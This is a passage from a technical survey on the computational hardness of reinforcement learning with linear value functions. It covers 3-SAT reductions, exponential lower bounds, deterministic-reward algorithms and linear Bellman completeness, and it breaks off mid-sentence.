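TensorPlan also has a hard optimization step. In each round, it must find the most optimistic θ that satisfies a list of polynomial equations. It was an open question whether an algorithm could do this in polynomial time, and the corresponding question for BiLin-UCB was also open. Kane and colleagues settled both in 2022 using environments that satisfy the strongest assumption in the table and have only two actions. Unless NP = RP, no randomized algorithm finds a good policy for all such environments in time polynomial in d.

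### An environment made from a formula

The construction is simpler with three actions. It starts from a 3-SAT formula φ with v variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, w*. An assignment w is a list of v numbers, +1 for each true variable and −1 for each false one, and dist(w, w*) is the number of variables on which w and w* differ.

The environment, $M_\varphi$, is a tree in which every state has an assignment w and a depth l, the number of steps taken so far. At the start, all variables are false. The rules are:

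1. If w does not satisfy φ, find the first clause in φ that w violates. Each of the three actions flips one of the clause's three variables, and the reward is 0.
2. If w satisfies φ, or if the depth has reached the horizon H, every action ends the episode. The reward is 1 with probability g(l, w) and 0 otherwise, where

$$g(l,w) = \left(1-\frac{l+\mathrm{dist}(w,w^*)}{H+v}\right)^r.$$

The exponent r is a whole number that the proof chooses later, and the horizon is $H = v^r$.

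Take v = 10 and r = 3, so H = 1000, and suppose that w* sets four variables to true. The starting assignment is then at distance 4 from w*, and

$$g = \left(1-\tfrac{4}{1010}\right)^3 \approx 0.988.$$

An all-false assignment can only violate clauses without negations. Suppose the first of these is "x₂ or x₅ or x₉", and that w* makes x₂ and x₅ true and x₉ false. Flipping x₂ or x₅ reduces the distance to w* from 4 to 3, while flipping x₉ increases it to 5.

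At least one of the three flips always brings the learner closer to w*. The current assignment makes all three parts of the clause false, while w* makes at least one of them true, so the two assignments differ on at least one of the three variables. A learner that always chose such a flip would reach w* in four steps and then earn a reward of 1 with probability 0.988. A learner that wandered until the last layer and ended up at distance 4 again would earn it with probability

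$$\left(1-\tfrac{1004}{1010}\right)^3 \approx 0.0000002.$$

### Why the optimal values are linear

The optimal value of every state is g(l, w). Each flip increases l by 1 and changes the distance to w* by 1, so the sum l + dist(w, w*) stays the same after a flip towards w* and grows by 2 after any other flip. A policy that always flips towards w* keeps the sum constant until the episode ends, so its chance of a reward at the end is g(l, w) at the starting state. No policy can do better, because the sum never decreases and g is smaller when the sum is larger. In the example, the value is still 0.988 after a correct first flip but falls to 0.982 after a wrong one.

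It remains to write g as a weighted sum of known features. The distance is linear in the entries of w*:

$$\mathrm{dist}(w,w^*) = \frac{v-\langle w,w^*\rangle}{2}$$

The expression inside the brackets of g is therefore $c_0 + c_1w_1^* + \cdots + c_vw_v^*$, where

$$c_0 = 1-\frac{l+v/2}{H+v}, \qquad c_i = \frac{w_i}{2(H+v)}.$$

The learner can compute these numbers from w and l. With two variables and r = 2, squaring the sum gives

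$$c_0^2 + 2c_0c_1\,w_1^* + 2c_0c_2\,w_2^* + c_1^2\,(w_1^*)^2 + c_2^2\,(w_2^*)^2 + 2c_1c_2\,w_1^*w_2^*.$$

Each term is a known coefficient times an unknown product of entries of w*. The coefficients form the feature vector ψ(s), and the products form the weight vector θ, which is the same in every state. For general r, each product has up to r factors, so there are at most $1+v+\cdots+v^r \le 2v^r$ products. The example has at most 1,111 features, while the last layer of the tree can have about 10⁴⁷⁷ states.

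If V* is linear, so is Q*. A flip earns no reward and leads deterministically to the next state, so Q*(s, a) equals the value of that state, and the pair (s, a) can have its features. In states where the episode ends, all actions have the same value, so each pair can have the features of the current state.

The tiny rewards at the last layer are necessary for this argument. Without them, V* would be zero at the last layer and in every state too deep for the learner to reach w* in time. The polynomial g is not zero in those states, so V* would no longer be linear in these features.

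The reduction also has to start from formulas with at most one solution. If a formula had two, the optimal value would depend on the distance to the nearer solution. It would then be the larger of two polynomials, which is generally not a polynomial.

### Using a learner to solve the formula

Suppose a fast learning algorithm finds good policies in all environments of this kind. To decide whether φ has a solution, we run the algorithm on a simulation of $M_\varphi$ and check whether the assignment it ends with satisfies φ.

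Most of the simulation is easy. To compute a transition, we find the first violated clause and flip a variable. The features depend only on w and l. If an assignment satisfies φ, its distance to w* is zero, so we can compute its reward probability from the depth alone. The exception is the last layer, where the reward depends on the distance to an unknown w*, so the simulator always returns a reward of 0 there.

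The simulated environment is therefore slightly wrong, and the learner's guarantee covers only the correct one. However, the learner would have to be very lucky to notice the difference. An assignment at the last layer pays 1 with probability at most

$$\left(\frac{v}{H+v}\right)^r \le v^{-(r^2-r)}.$$

For v = 10 and r = 3, this is about one in a million. The proof considers algorithms that run for at most $v^{r^2/4}$ steps, so they visit the last layer at most that many times. For r ≥ 2, the probability that at least one of these visits would have earned a reward in the true environment is at most $v^{-r^2/4}$, which is below 1/5 for large v.

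The learner succeeds in the true environment with probability at least 9/10. Even if all its failures happened in runs without a reward at the last layer, it would succeed in those runs with probability at least

$$\frac{9/10-1/5}{4/5} = \frac{7}{8}.$$

Such a run looks exactly the same in the true environment and in the simulator, so the learner also succeeds with probability at least 7/8 in the simulator.

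A successful learner finds w*. The optimal value at the start is at least $(1-v/(H+v))^r$, which is above 1/2 for large v and about 0.97 in the example. A policy that never reaches w* has value near 0, so any policy within 1/4 of the optimum ends at w*. We check the final assignment against φ and answer yes exactly when it satisfies every clause, so a yes is always correct, as with the engraved lock. If φ has no solution, the simulator never gives a reward, the check fails, and the answer is no.

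### Choosing the exponent

As the exponent r increases, the number of features grows like $v^r$, but the reward probability at the last layer shrinks like $v^{-r^2}$. For large enough r, an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of features has no realistic chance of seeing a reward at the last layer.

If the learner takes time $d^q$, Kane and colleagues set $r = 8q$. Since $d$ is at most $v^{2r}$ for large $v$, $d^q$ is at most $v^{2rq} = v^{r^2/4}$, as the proof requires. Each simulated query takes time proportional to $d$, so the procedure solves formulas in time on the order of $v^{8q+16q^2}$.

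For a learner that runs in time proportional to d, q is 1 and r is 8. With ten variables, this gives 200 million features and a last-layer reward probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, while the learner may take up to 10¹⁶ steps. The resulting formula-solver takes on the order of $v^{24}$ time, far slower than trying all 1,024 assignments. Trying all assignments becomes the slower method above about 180 variables, where $2^v$ exceeds $v^{24}$. If NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time method can solve satisfiability, however large its exponent.

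The theorem of Valiant and Vazirani extends the result from formulas with one solution to all formulas. Their procedure adds random parity conditions to a formula, such as "an even number of x₁, x₄ and x₇ are true". Each condition removes about half the solutions, and with the right number of conditions there is a fair chance that exactly one remains. An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable. We can solve any formula by repeating the procedure, running a solver for formulas with at most one solution on each new formula, and checking every assignment it proposes. A fast learner would therefore imply NP = RP.

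For their second theorem, Kane and colleagues let r grow with the formula, to about $\sqrt{v}/\log v$. The number of features d is then roughly $2^{\sqrt{v}}$, and a learner running in time $d^{O(\log d/\log\log d)}$ would solve formulas with at most one solution in time $2^{O(v/\log v)}$. The learner's running time is quasi-polynomial in d, meaning that its exponent grows with d, but slowly. Ignoring constants, the exponent is about 4.6 for a million features and about 100 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

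Valiant and Vazirani's theorem is too coarse for this second result, because it would still hold if formulas with one solution took time $2^{\sqrt{v}}$ and general ones took $2^v$. Kane and colleagues instead used a sharper result by Calabro and colleagues. It shows that, under rETH, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that no randomized algorithm solves formulas with at most one solution in time $2^{cv}$. Now that rETH is false, the quasi-polynomial bound requires assuming directly that these formulas take longer than $2^{O(v/\log v)}$.

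A more general version of the reduction gives slightly weaker bounds from a much safer assumption. For every m ≥ 0 and q ≥ 1, a learner running in time $d^{\,q(\log d)^{m/(m+2)}}$ would solve formulas with at most one solution in time $v^{C(\log v)^m}$, where C depends on q and m. For m = 0, this is the polynomial result. For m = 2, it rules out learners running in time $d^{\,q\sqrt{\log d}}$, unless such formulas can be solved in time $v^{O(\log^2 v)}$. The 3-SAT algorithms known as of October 2026 are far slower than that. Valiant and Vazirani's theorem is precise enough here, because a quasi-polynomial running time stays quasi-polynomial when the formula grows polynomially.

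Kane and colleagues left open whether a similar construction could prove an exponential bound. Kane, Lovett and colleagues proved one under rETH the following year, in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023).

### Two actions instead of three

To reduce the number of actions to two, Kane and colleagues split each choice into two steps. In a state whose first violated clause contains the variables $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$, one action flips $x_k$. The other leads to an intermediate state, where the learner flips either $x_i$ or $x_j$. The depth l does not count intermediate states.

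An intermediate state has the same value as the state before it if flipping $x_i$ or $x_j$ brings the learner closer to w*. If both variables already agree with w*, any flip is a mistake and increases l + dist(w, w*) by 2. The value is therefore

$$\left(1-\frac{l+\mathrm{dist}(w,w^*)+2\,I}{H+v}\right)^r, \qquad I = \frac{(1+w_iw_i^*)(1+w_jw_j^*)}{4}.$$

The indicator I is 1 if both variables agree with w* and 0 otherwise. It is quadratic in the entries of w*, so the whole expression is a polynomial of degree 2r instead of r. The number of features rises to at most $2v^{2r}$, and setting r = 12q instead of 8q compensates for this increase.

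### Reading the answer from the transitions

$M_\varphi$ requires few samples because its transitions reveal the formula, much like the engraving on the combination lock. If the three actions in some state flip x₂, x₅ and x₉, the learner knows that the first violated clause contains these variables. It also knows which of them the clause negates, since the current assignment makes every literal in the clause false. So each state reveals a complete clause.

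A learner with unlimited computing power can keep a list of the clauses it has seen and find, by brute force, an assignment w′ that satisfies all of them. It then walks towards w′. If the current state's first violated clause is on the list, w′ satisfies it, so one of the three flips brings the learner closer to w′. Otherwise, the learner has found a new clause. When the learner reaches w′, either w′ satisfies the whole formula or the first clause it violates is new.

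Each failed episode therefore adds at least one clause to the list. With 10 variables and 40 clauses, the learner reaches w* after at most 40 failed episodes of at most 10 steps each, but it has to solve a satisfiability problem before each episode. This method cannot solve the environment of Weisz, Szepesvári and György, because the transitions there carry no information about the secret corner.

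The optimal policy also depends on very small differences in value. At the start of the example, a correct flip is worth only about 0.006 more than a wrong one, and just before the last layer the difference is about 0.0000002. Kane and colleagues suggest that an additional assumption might make fast learning possible, such as a large enough gap between the best action's value and those of the other actions.

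### Why exact rewards make the problem easy

The proof depends on random rewards. If transitions and rewards are both deterministic, a fast algorithm called optimistic constraint propagation needs only Q* to be linear (Wen and Van Roy, 2013, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*).

The algorithm keeps a list of upper and lower bounds on the Q-values of the state-action pairs it has visited. In each state, it takes the action whose Q-value could be highest under these bounds. After each episode, it adds new bounds for every pair it visited. The upper bound is the observed reward plus the highest value that the next state could have, and the lower bound is the reward plus the lowest value that the next state could have.

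A state-action pair is known if its features are a linear combination of features whose values the algorithm has already learned exactly. If an episode visits unknown pairs, the algorithm knows the exact value of everything after the last one. The reward is also exact, so the new upper and lower bounds for that last pair coincide, and the algorithm learns a new linear equation for the weights. With K features and separate weights for each of the H steps, this can happen at most KH times. In any other episode, the algorithm already knew the exact values of all the actions it took, and since it chose them optimistically, they were optimal. So it plays at most KH suboptimal episodes.

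With linear features, all the bounds are linear inequalities in the weights, so the algorithm can compute the highest and lowest possible values in polynomial time by linear programming. This is also a search for the most optimistic values consistent with the data, but because the bounds are plain numbers, no unknown maximum appears in the constraints. Wen and Van Roy tested the algorithm on a chain of 50 states that pays a reward only at the far end. With 20 features per step, it learned to reach the reward in about 900 episodes. A learner exploring at random would take about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes on average to reach it for the first time.

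Exact rewards would also reveal the secret in $M_\varphi$. Suppose the last layer in the example paid its average reward of 0.00000021 directly, instead of paying 1 with that probability. The cube root of this reward, multiplied by 1010, is 6, so the learner would know that its assignment agrees with w* on six variables and differs on four. This gives one exact linear equation in the ten unknown entries of w*, and ten independent equations of this kind determine w*. With random rewards, the learner would need about 4.8 million visits to the last layer on average to see a single reward of 1, and many more to estimate the distance.

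This does not give a fast way to solve formulas, because simulating the exact rewards requires knowing w*. If a simulator instead returned a reward of 0 at the last layer, the learner could detect the difference on its first visit there.

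## Strengthening the bound from super-polynomial to exponential

In the environment $M_\varphi$, which Kane and colleagues built in 2022, an assignment at the last layer gives a reward of 1 with probability about $v^{-(r^2-r)}$. Their proof works only while the learner observes only zero rewards there. With $d \approx v^r$ features, this probability is about $d^{-(r-1)}$, so for r = 3 a learner can expect a reward after about d² visits. Rewards are more frequent at assignments closer to w*, so with enough visits a learner can estimate distances to w* and use them to work out w*.

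An exponential bound requires a last layer that gives no reward during about $e^{d^c}$ visits, for some constant c > 0. A larger r makes rewards rarer but also adds features. Kane and colleagues got only a quasi-polynomial bound, even with the largest r that the assumed hardness of 3-SAT allowed.

A different polynomial would not help much. Suppose the optimal value is a polynomial of degree r in l + dist(w, w*), the number of steps taken plus the remaining distance. If the value is at most δ throughout the last layer, where this sum lies between H and H + v, then by an inequality of Chebyshev it is at most about $(4H/v)^r\,\delta$ at the start. The starting value has to be a constant, so δ cannot be much smaller than $(v/4H)^r$. For $H = v^r$, this is $v^{-(r^2-r)}$ up to a factor of $4^r$, which $M_\varphi$ already achieves.

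### Why an exponential reward needs too many features

An exponentially decaying reward probability falls fast enough. Suppose the reward probability in $M_\varphi$ were $e^{-(l+\mathrm{dist}(w,w^*))/v}$ and the horizon were $v^2$. The value at the start would be at least $1/e$, and an assignment at the last layer would give a reward with probability at most $e^{-v}$. Flipping towards $w^*$ would still be optimal, because the value would still depend only on $l+\mathrm{dist}(w,w^*)$.

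But the value would no longer be linear in a small number of features. With $\beta = e^{-1/v}$, the part that depends on w* is

$$e^{-\mathrm{dist}(w,w^*)/v} = \prod_{i=1}^{v}\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}+\frac{1-\beta}{2}\,w_iw_i^*\right).$$

Each factor is 1 if w and w* agree on variable i and β if they differ. Expanding the full product gives $2^v$ different products of entries of w*, all with nonzero coefficients. The table of the full product's values, with a row for every w and a column for every possible w*, has rank $2^v$, so no smaller set of features can work for every w*. For 100 variables, that is about 10³⁰ features.

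### A game in rounds

In 2023, Kane and colleagues combined an exponentially small reward with few features by making the reward probability a product of many factors, nearly all of which the learner can compute from its own past actions.

The environment again encodes a formula with v variables, and w* is one of its satisfying assignments. An episode consists of h rounds of v steps each. At the start of a round, all variables are free. The rules are:

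1. As long as some violated clause contains only free variables, the learner must flip one of the three variables of such a clause. The flipped variable is then settled until the end of the round.
2. When no such clause is left, the learner goes through the remaining free variables one at a time. It flips or keeps each, which settles it.
3. The episode ends after the last round, or as soon as the assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses, where ε is a small constant. Only then can the learner receive a reward, which is 1 or 0.

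Suppose the learner flips $x_1$ variables in the first round, $x_2$ in the second, and so on, and the episode ends after round n at distance D from w*. The probability of a reward is

$$g_1(x_1)\,g_2(x_2)\cdots g_n(x_n)\,g_{n+1}(D), \qquad g_i(x)\approx e^{-c_ix}, \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{v^{q-1}(3-i/h)}.$$

The number of rounds is $h = \alpha v^{q-1}$, where α is a small constant and q is a whole number that sets the horizon, $H = \alpha v^q$. The function $g_i$ is the degree-p Taylor polynomial of $e^{-c_ix}$, which for p = 2 is $1 - c_ix + (c_ix)^2/2$. The rates $c_i$ rise slowly over the rounds, from about $1/(3v^{q-1})$ to $1/(2v^{q-1})$.

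If the episode ends mid-round, the reward probability is the one the learner would get after correcting all the free variables that are still wrong.

Consider a learner that corrects each wrong variable at the first opportunity. Suppose that it has made x flips so far in round n, that F free variables are wrong, and that S settled variables are wrong. It corrects the first group in this round and the second group in the next, so its value is

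$$g_1(x_1)\cdots g_{n-1}(x_{n-1})\; g_n(x+F)\; g_{n+1}(S).$$

The learner can calculate the factors for past rounds, so they can be part of the features. Only F and S depend on w*, and both are linear in its entries. The value is therefore a polynomial of degree 2p in w*, regardless of the number of past rounds, and $2v^{2p}$ features are enough. For p = 2, that is $2v^4$.

### One round on a small formula

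Kane and colleagues illustrate a round with a formula that has five variables and five clauses:

1. a or not b or c
2. c or d or e
3. a or d or e
4. a or not b or not c
5. a or not b or not e

At the start, only b is true, which violates clauses 1, 2 and 3. The assignment w* makes a, b and e true and c and d false, so the starting values of a and e are wrong. The numbers below are for p = 2, q = 4 and ten rounds, with the episode ending early only if all five clauses hold.

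| What the learner does | True variables | x | F | S | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of round 1 | b | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.99450 |
| Clause 1: flips c, a mistake | b, c | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.98893 |
| Clause 3: flips e, correctly | b, c, e | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.98893 |
| Variable a: flips it | a, b, c, e | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.98893 |
| Variable a: keeps it instead | b, c, e | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.98883 |

Flipping c satisfies clause 2, so clause 3 is the only remaining violated clause whose variables are all free. After e is flipped, clauses 4 and 5 are violated, but c and e are already settled. The forced part of the round is then over, and the learner decides about a, b and d separately.

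A correct flip leaves the value unchanged, because it moves one variable from F to x. A wrong flip adds two flips to the total, because the learner has to undo it in the next round. If the learner flips a, all five clauses hold and the episode ends, although c still differs from w*. The reward probability is then $g_1(3)\,g_2(1)$, as if the learner still had to correct c in the second round.

### Why correcting now beats waiting

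The last two rows of the table differ because the rates rise. A learner that keeps $a$ has to flip it in the second round, where each flip reduces the value by a slightly larger factor. The value is $g_1(3)\,g_2(1)$ for flipping now and $g_1(2)\,g_2(2)$ for waiting. With exact exponentials, waiting multiplies the value by $e^{-(c_2-c_1)}$, which is about 0.9999. If the rates were equal, this factor would be 1, and the small errors of the Taylor polynomials would determine which choice was better. A learner might then do best by postponing its flips, and the value formula above would no longer describe optimal play.

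The difference between the rates of two consecutive rounds therefore has to outweigh the Taylor errors. The difference is on the order of $1/(\alpha v^{2q-2})$, and the errors are at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{v^{(q-2)(p+1)}\,2^{p+1}}.$$

For p = 2 and q = 4, both expressions contain $v^{-6}$, and a small enough α makes the difference larger than the errors. With the shorter horizon q = 2, the powers of v in the error bound cancel. Only the factor $2^{p+1}$ can then make the errors smaller than about 1/v², so p has to grow to $2\log_2 v$.

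Under these conditions, Kane and colleagues prove that it is optimal to correct wrong variables as early as possible. Any path to w* has to flip every wrong variable at least once, an unnecessary flip requires an extra one later, and postponing a flip makes it reduce the return more. The formula above is therefore V*, and Q* is linear too, as in $M_\varphi$.

### Why the learner must flip

The forced flips at the start of each round are necessary because $g_i(0) = 1$. Without them, a learner could keep every variable in every round and receive the reward with probability $g_{h+1}(D)$. For q = 4, this probability is at least about $1 - 1/(2v^2)$, so this policy would be near-optimal. The learner could also estimate D from the reward frequency in roughly $v^4$ episodes.

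A forced flip must not harm a learner that plays optimally, so the choice is always among the three variables of a violated clause, at least one of which is wrong, as in $M_\varphi$. All three must also be free, since otherwise the learner could undo a flip within the same round.

One forced flip per round would not be enough, because the rates of all the rounds add up to only about 0.4α. The reward probability at the last layer would then be about $e^{-0.4\alpha}$, which is close to 1. In the small example, ten rounds with two flips each would reduce it only to about 0.93. The reward probability becomes exponentially small in v only if the learner is forced to make a number of flips proportional to v in every round.

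An ordinary formula does not guarantee this. A learner may easily find an assignment that violates only one clause, and then a single flip can end the forced part of the round. If one variable appears in most clauses, fixing its value may also leave no violated clause with three free variables.

### Gap 3-SAT

Kane and colleagues therefore start from a restricted problem, gap 3-SAT with bounded occurrences. Each variable appears in at most b clauses, and either the formula is satisfiable or every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of the clauses, where b and ε are constants. The task is to decide which case holds.

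Since an episode ends once the assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses, at least a fraction ε is violated at the start of every round. Each flip settles one variable and excludes at most b of these clauses from the forced part. For example, take a formula with 10,000 variables and 40,000 clauses, with ε = 1% and b = 20. At least 400 clauses are violated and each flip excludes at most 20, so the learner must make at least 20 forced flips per round. In general, the learner makes at least εv/b forced flips per round if there are at least v clauses. The reward probability at the last layer is then at most $e^{-cv}$, where c is proportional to αε/b.

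The constant c can be very small. With the proportions of this example and α = 0.08, the guaranteed bound would fall below 1/8 only at about 32,000 variables, where the environment would have about 2 × 10¹⁸ features. The result therefore describes how the difficulty grows but does not establish how hard environments of practical size are.

The restricted problem is almost as hard as 3-SAT. The proof uses Moshkovitz and Raz's version of the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which encodes a solution so that a randomized test can check it by reading only two symbols. A formula of size n needs only n different tests, up to logarithmic factors, and a fixed number of clauses can express each test. If the formula has a solution, some encoding passes every test. Otherwise, every encoding fails a constant fraction of them, which creates the gap. A second transformation, by Papadimitriou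 and Yannakakis, limits the number of clauses per variable and enlarges the formula by only a constant factor. So if 3-SAT takes time exponential in n, gap 3-SAT with v variables takes time exponential in v divided by a power of log v.

The rest of the reduction resembles the one for $M_\varphi$. The simulator returns a reward of 0 at the last layer, and a learner that runs for much less than $e^{cv}$ steps would probably get the same rewards in the real MDP. The optimal value is at least 1/4, so a policy within 1/8 of it must end the episode early. As soon as an assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses, the simulation stops and outputs "satisfiable", because an unsatisfiable formula of this kind has no such assignment.

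The simulator never has to calculate the reward for an early ending, so the formula may have many solutions, and w* can be any one of them. The 2023 reduction therefore doesn't need Valiant and Vazirani's theorem. The number of features also doesn't depend on the learner's running time, whereas in $M_\varphi$ the exponent r had to grow with the exponent of that running time. As a result, the environments with $2v^4$ features are hard for every polynomial-time learner unless NP = RP.

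### The two lower bounds

Both theorems concern the same setting as the 2022 results, with three actions. The learner must come within 1/8 of the optimal value with probability at least 9/10.

The choice p = 2 and q = 4 makes d and H both proportional to $v^4$. Kane and colleagues conclude that, under rETH, no randomized algorithm solves all these problems in time

$$\exp\left(\tilde O\left(\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/4})\right)\right),$$

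where the tilde hides powers of log d and log H. This also rules out quasi-polynomial algorithms like those that exist for some partially observed environments.

Choosing $p = 2\log_2 v$ and $q = 2$ gives a horizon proportional to $v^2$ and about $v^{4\log_2 v}$ features. The theorem is that, under rETH, no randomized algorithm runs in time $\exp(\tilde O(\sqrt H))$ when $d \ge H^{\log H}$. For a horizon of 1,000 and base-2 logarithms, this condition requires at least about $10^{30}$ features.

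### How close the known algorithms come

For a fixed number of actions and bounded features and weights, the problem can be solved in time $\exp(\tilde O(\min(d,\sqrt H)))$. One algorithm gives the $d$ term and another gives the $\sqrt H$ term, and both need exponentially many episodes as well as exponential time.

The algorithm that is exponential in d tries every weight vector on a fine grid. One of them lies within $\varepsilon/(2H\sqrt d)$ of the true weights, where ε is now the allowed loss of reward. Its predictions of Q* are off by at most ε/(2H), so choosing the action with the highest predicted value loses at most ε/H per step and ε in total. The algorithm plays each vector's policy often enough to estimate its reward and keeps the policy with the highest estimate. The grid has about $\exp(c\,d\log(Hd/\varepsilon))$ points for some constant c.

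Kane and colleagues credit Ruosong Wang with the algorithm that is exponential in √H. It divides the episode into √H blocks of √H steps. At the start of each block, it keeps at most d state-action pairs whose features span those of the other pairs it needs. Since Q* is linear, its values at the kept pairs determine its values at the others. To estimate Q* at a kept pair, the algorithm tries every sequence of actions up to the next block, adds the reward along the way to the estimated value at the end, and takes the highest total. With two actions and 100 steps, each block has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 action sequences, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for the whole episode.

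However, errors can grow by a factor of about $d$ from each block to the one before it, so the estimates in the last block must be accurate to about $(2d)^{-\sqrt H}$, which takes about $(2d)^{2\sqrt H}$ samples. With longer blocks there would be too many sequences, and with shorter blocks the errors would multiply too many times.

The table compares these algorithms with the lower bounds, ignoring constants in the horizon and logarithmic factors in the exponents. Kane and colleagues use the first and last rows. The middle row, p = q = 3, also satisfies their condition on the Taylor errors.

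| Features d | Horizon H | Time the lower bound excludes | Time of the best general algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2v^4$ | $v^4$ | $e^{v}$ | $e^{v^2}$ |
| $2v^6$ | $v^3$ | $e^{v}$ | $e^{v^{1.5}}$ |
| $2v^{4\log_2 v}$ | $v^2$ | $e^{v}$ | $e^{v}$ |

The lower and upper bounds match only in the last row. These environments cannot close the gap in the other rows, because the brute-force method for $M_\varphi$ solves them in about $2^v$ time. It finds an assignment that satisfies all the clauses seen so far and walks to it, and here it needs only one round per attempt. A stronger lower bound would need environments that take longer to solve than exhaustive search over $v$ variables, or that encode the formula with fewer features and steps.

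Kane and colleagues leave two questions open. The first is whether the √H bound still holds if d is polynomial in H. The second is whether a polynomial horizon is enough for a bound exponential in d, since their proof can be modified to give one only if the horizon is also exponential in d. There seems to be no later improvement of either bound for linear Q* and V*. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) has the closest later result, a bound of about $\exp(d^{1/3})$ under rETH, but it assumes instead that the values of a whole set of policies are linear.

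### The bounds after the refutation of rETH

Since rETH is false, both exponential theorems need a weaker assumption in its place.

OpenAI's algorithm lowers the exponent for 3-SAT by at most about a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. The theorems already ignore powers of logarithms in the exponent, and the PCP step loses such powers anyway. Both bounds still hold as stated above if, for some constant $k$, randomized algorithms need time $2^{n/(\log n)^k}$ to solve 3-SAT formulas with $n$ variables and $\Theta(n)$ clauses. The new algorithms are compatible with this assumption, but they make it harder to be confident that the true exponent is nearly linear.

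Gasarch's more cautious hypothesis is that 3-SAT takes time $2^{n^\kappa}$ for some κ between 0 and 1. Under a randomized version of this hypothesis for the same formulas, the bounds become about $\exp(\min(d,H)^{\kappa/4})$ and, for $d \ge H^{\log H}$, about $\exp(H^{\kappa/2})$. For κ = 1/2, the exponents are $\min(d,H)^{1/8}$ and $H^{1/4}$.

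## Linear Bellman completeness: fast algorithms for special cases

Linear Bellman completeness lies between linear optimal values, which are not enough for fast learning unless NP = RP, and linear MDPs, where LSVI-UCB is fast. It concerns the Bellman backup, the operation that dynamic programming performs at each step. The backup of a function f at step h + 1 is

$$(\mathcal{T}_h f)(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} f(s',a')\;\middle|\; s,a\right].$$

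An MDP is linear Bellman complete if the backup of every linear function is linear. For every weight vector w there must be a weight vector w′ such that, for all s and a,

$$\langle w',\phi_h(s,a)\rangle = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}\langle w,\phi_{h+1}(s',a')\rangle\;\middle|\; s,a\right].$$

Setting w = 0 shows that the expected rewards are linear. Q* is also linear, because H Bellman backups starting from zero produce it. But the condition also applies to weights unrelated to Q*.

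Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, give an example of a linear Bellman complete MDP with two steps and one feature. In a rescaled version, the left action at the start has feature 1 and leads to state A, and the right action has feature 2 and leads to state B. The two actions in A have features 1 and −1, and those in B have 2 and −2. All rewards are 0. Under a weight w, the best action is worth |w| in A and 2|w| in B. The backup is therefore |w| times the feature of the first action, which is linear in the feature, so the MDP is complete.

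The environments $M_\varphi$ that encode formulas are not linear Bellman complete in general. For example, suppose a weight vector assigns value only to states where x₁ is true. Its Bellman backup depends on whether the learner can flip x₁ next, which depends on whether the first violated clause contains x₁. The backup is generally not a low-degree polynomial in the assignment.

### What the condition includes

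Every linear MDP is linear Bellman complete, because the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in the features. Zanette and colleagues proved that the converse is false in the paper that introduced ELEANOR.

The condition also covers the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control theory in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost is quadratic. Suppose the state x and the action a are single numbers, the next state is x + a, the reward is −x² − a², and the features are x², xa and a². If the best value from the next state x′ is −p(x′)² for some p ≥ 0, the backup is

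$$-x^2-a^2-p(x+a)^2 = -(1+p)\,x^2 - 2p\,xa - (1+p)\,a^2,$$

which is linear in the features. The best action is −px/(1 + p), and the value is again a negative multiple of x². Some other weights would make ever larger actions ever better, so no best action would exist. Wu, Sekhari and colleagues (2024), in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics*, therefore include the regulator only for a convex subset of the linear functions.

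*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that adding features can destroy completeness. In the example with states A and B, suppose we add a second feature that equals 1 for every action at the second step. Weights that use only this feature can give both states the value 1. The backup is then 1 for both first actions, but their features are 1 and 2, so no single weight gives 1 for both. By contrast, if every policy's values are linear, they stay linear when we add features.

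### Why value iteration needs it

Least-squares value iteration fits weights to targets, which are the rewards plus estimated next-state values. Without completeness, there may be no weights that fit these targets, and the errors can grow from step to step. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that the estimates can diverge.

For example, suppose there is one action, every reward is 0, and every state leads to a state with feature 2. Half the data come from that state and half from a state with feature 1. The true values are 0, so Q* is linear. But if the weight at the next step is w instead of 0, the target is 2w in both states, and least squares returns a weight of 1.2w. An error of 0.01 in the weight grows to about 2.4 over 30 steps.

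With linear Bellman completeness, the regression targets are linear in the features on average, and value iteration works if the data cover enough feature directions. A learner with a generative model can collect such data directly, but a learner with only episodic access has to find policies that reach those directions.

### Why the usual exploration methods fail

Completeness is a statement about linear functions, and neither the bonus that LSVI-UCB adds to its estimates nor its cap at H is linear.

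Golowich and Moitra use another example with one feature to show the problem with the bonus. Both actions at the start have feature 1. The left action leads to state X, whose actions have features 1 and −1, and the right action leads to Y or Z with equal probability. The actions in Y have features 2 and 0, and those in Z have −2 and 0. Under a weight w, X is worth |w|, one of Y and Z is worth 2|w|, and the other is worth 0, so both first actions have the backup |w| and the MDP is complete. LSVI-UCB's bonus is proportional to the size of the feature, so the largest bonus in Y and Z is twice the one in X. With the bonus added, the two first actions need different values even though they have the same feature.

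The cap causes a similar problem in the example with states A and B. With a weight of 2, A is worth 2 and B is worth 4. Capped at H = 2, both are worth 2, and no single weight gives that value to both A, whose feature is 1, and B, whose feature is 2.

Another standard method collects a small set of policies that reach every important state and ignores states that are hard to reach. Its analysis replaces the ignored states with states of value zero, which can also break completeness. If Z were replaced this way, a weight of −1 would give the left action a backup of 1 and the right action a backup of 0.

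OLIVE, ELEANOR, GOLF and BiLin-UCB avoid these problems because they consider only linear functions, but they depend on the slow search of global optimism.

### FRANCIS: when every direction is reachable

Zanette, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm, FRANCIS. It assumes that the learner can reach every feature direction. If $\bar\phi_{\pi,h}$ is the average feature vector at step h under policy π, the explorability coefficient is

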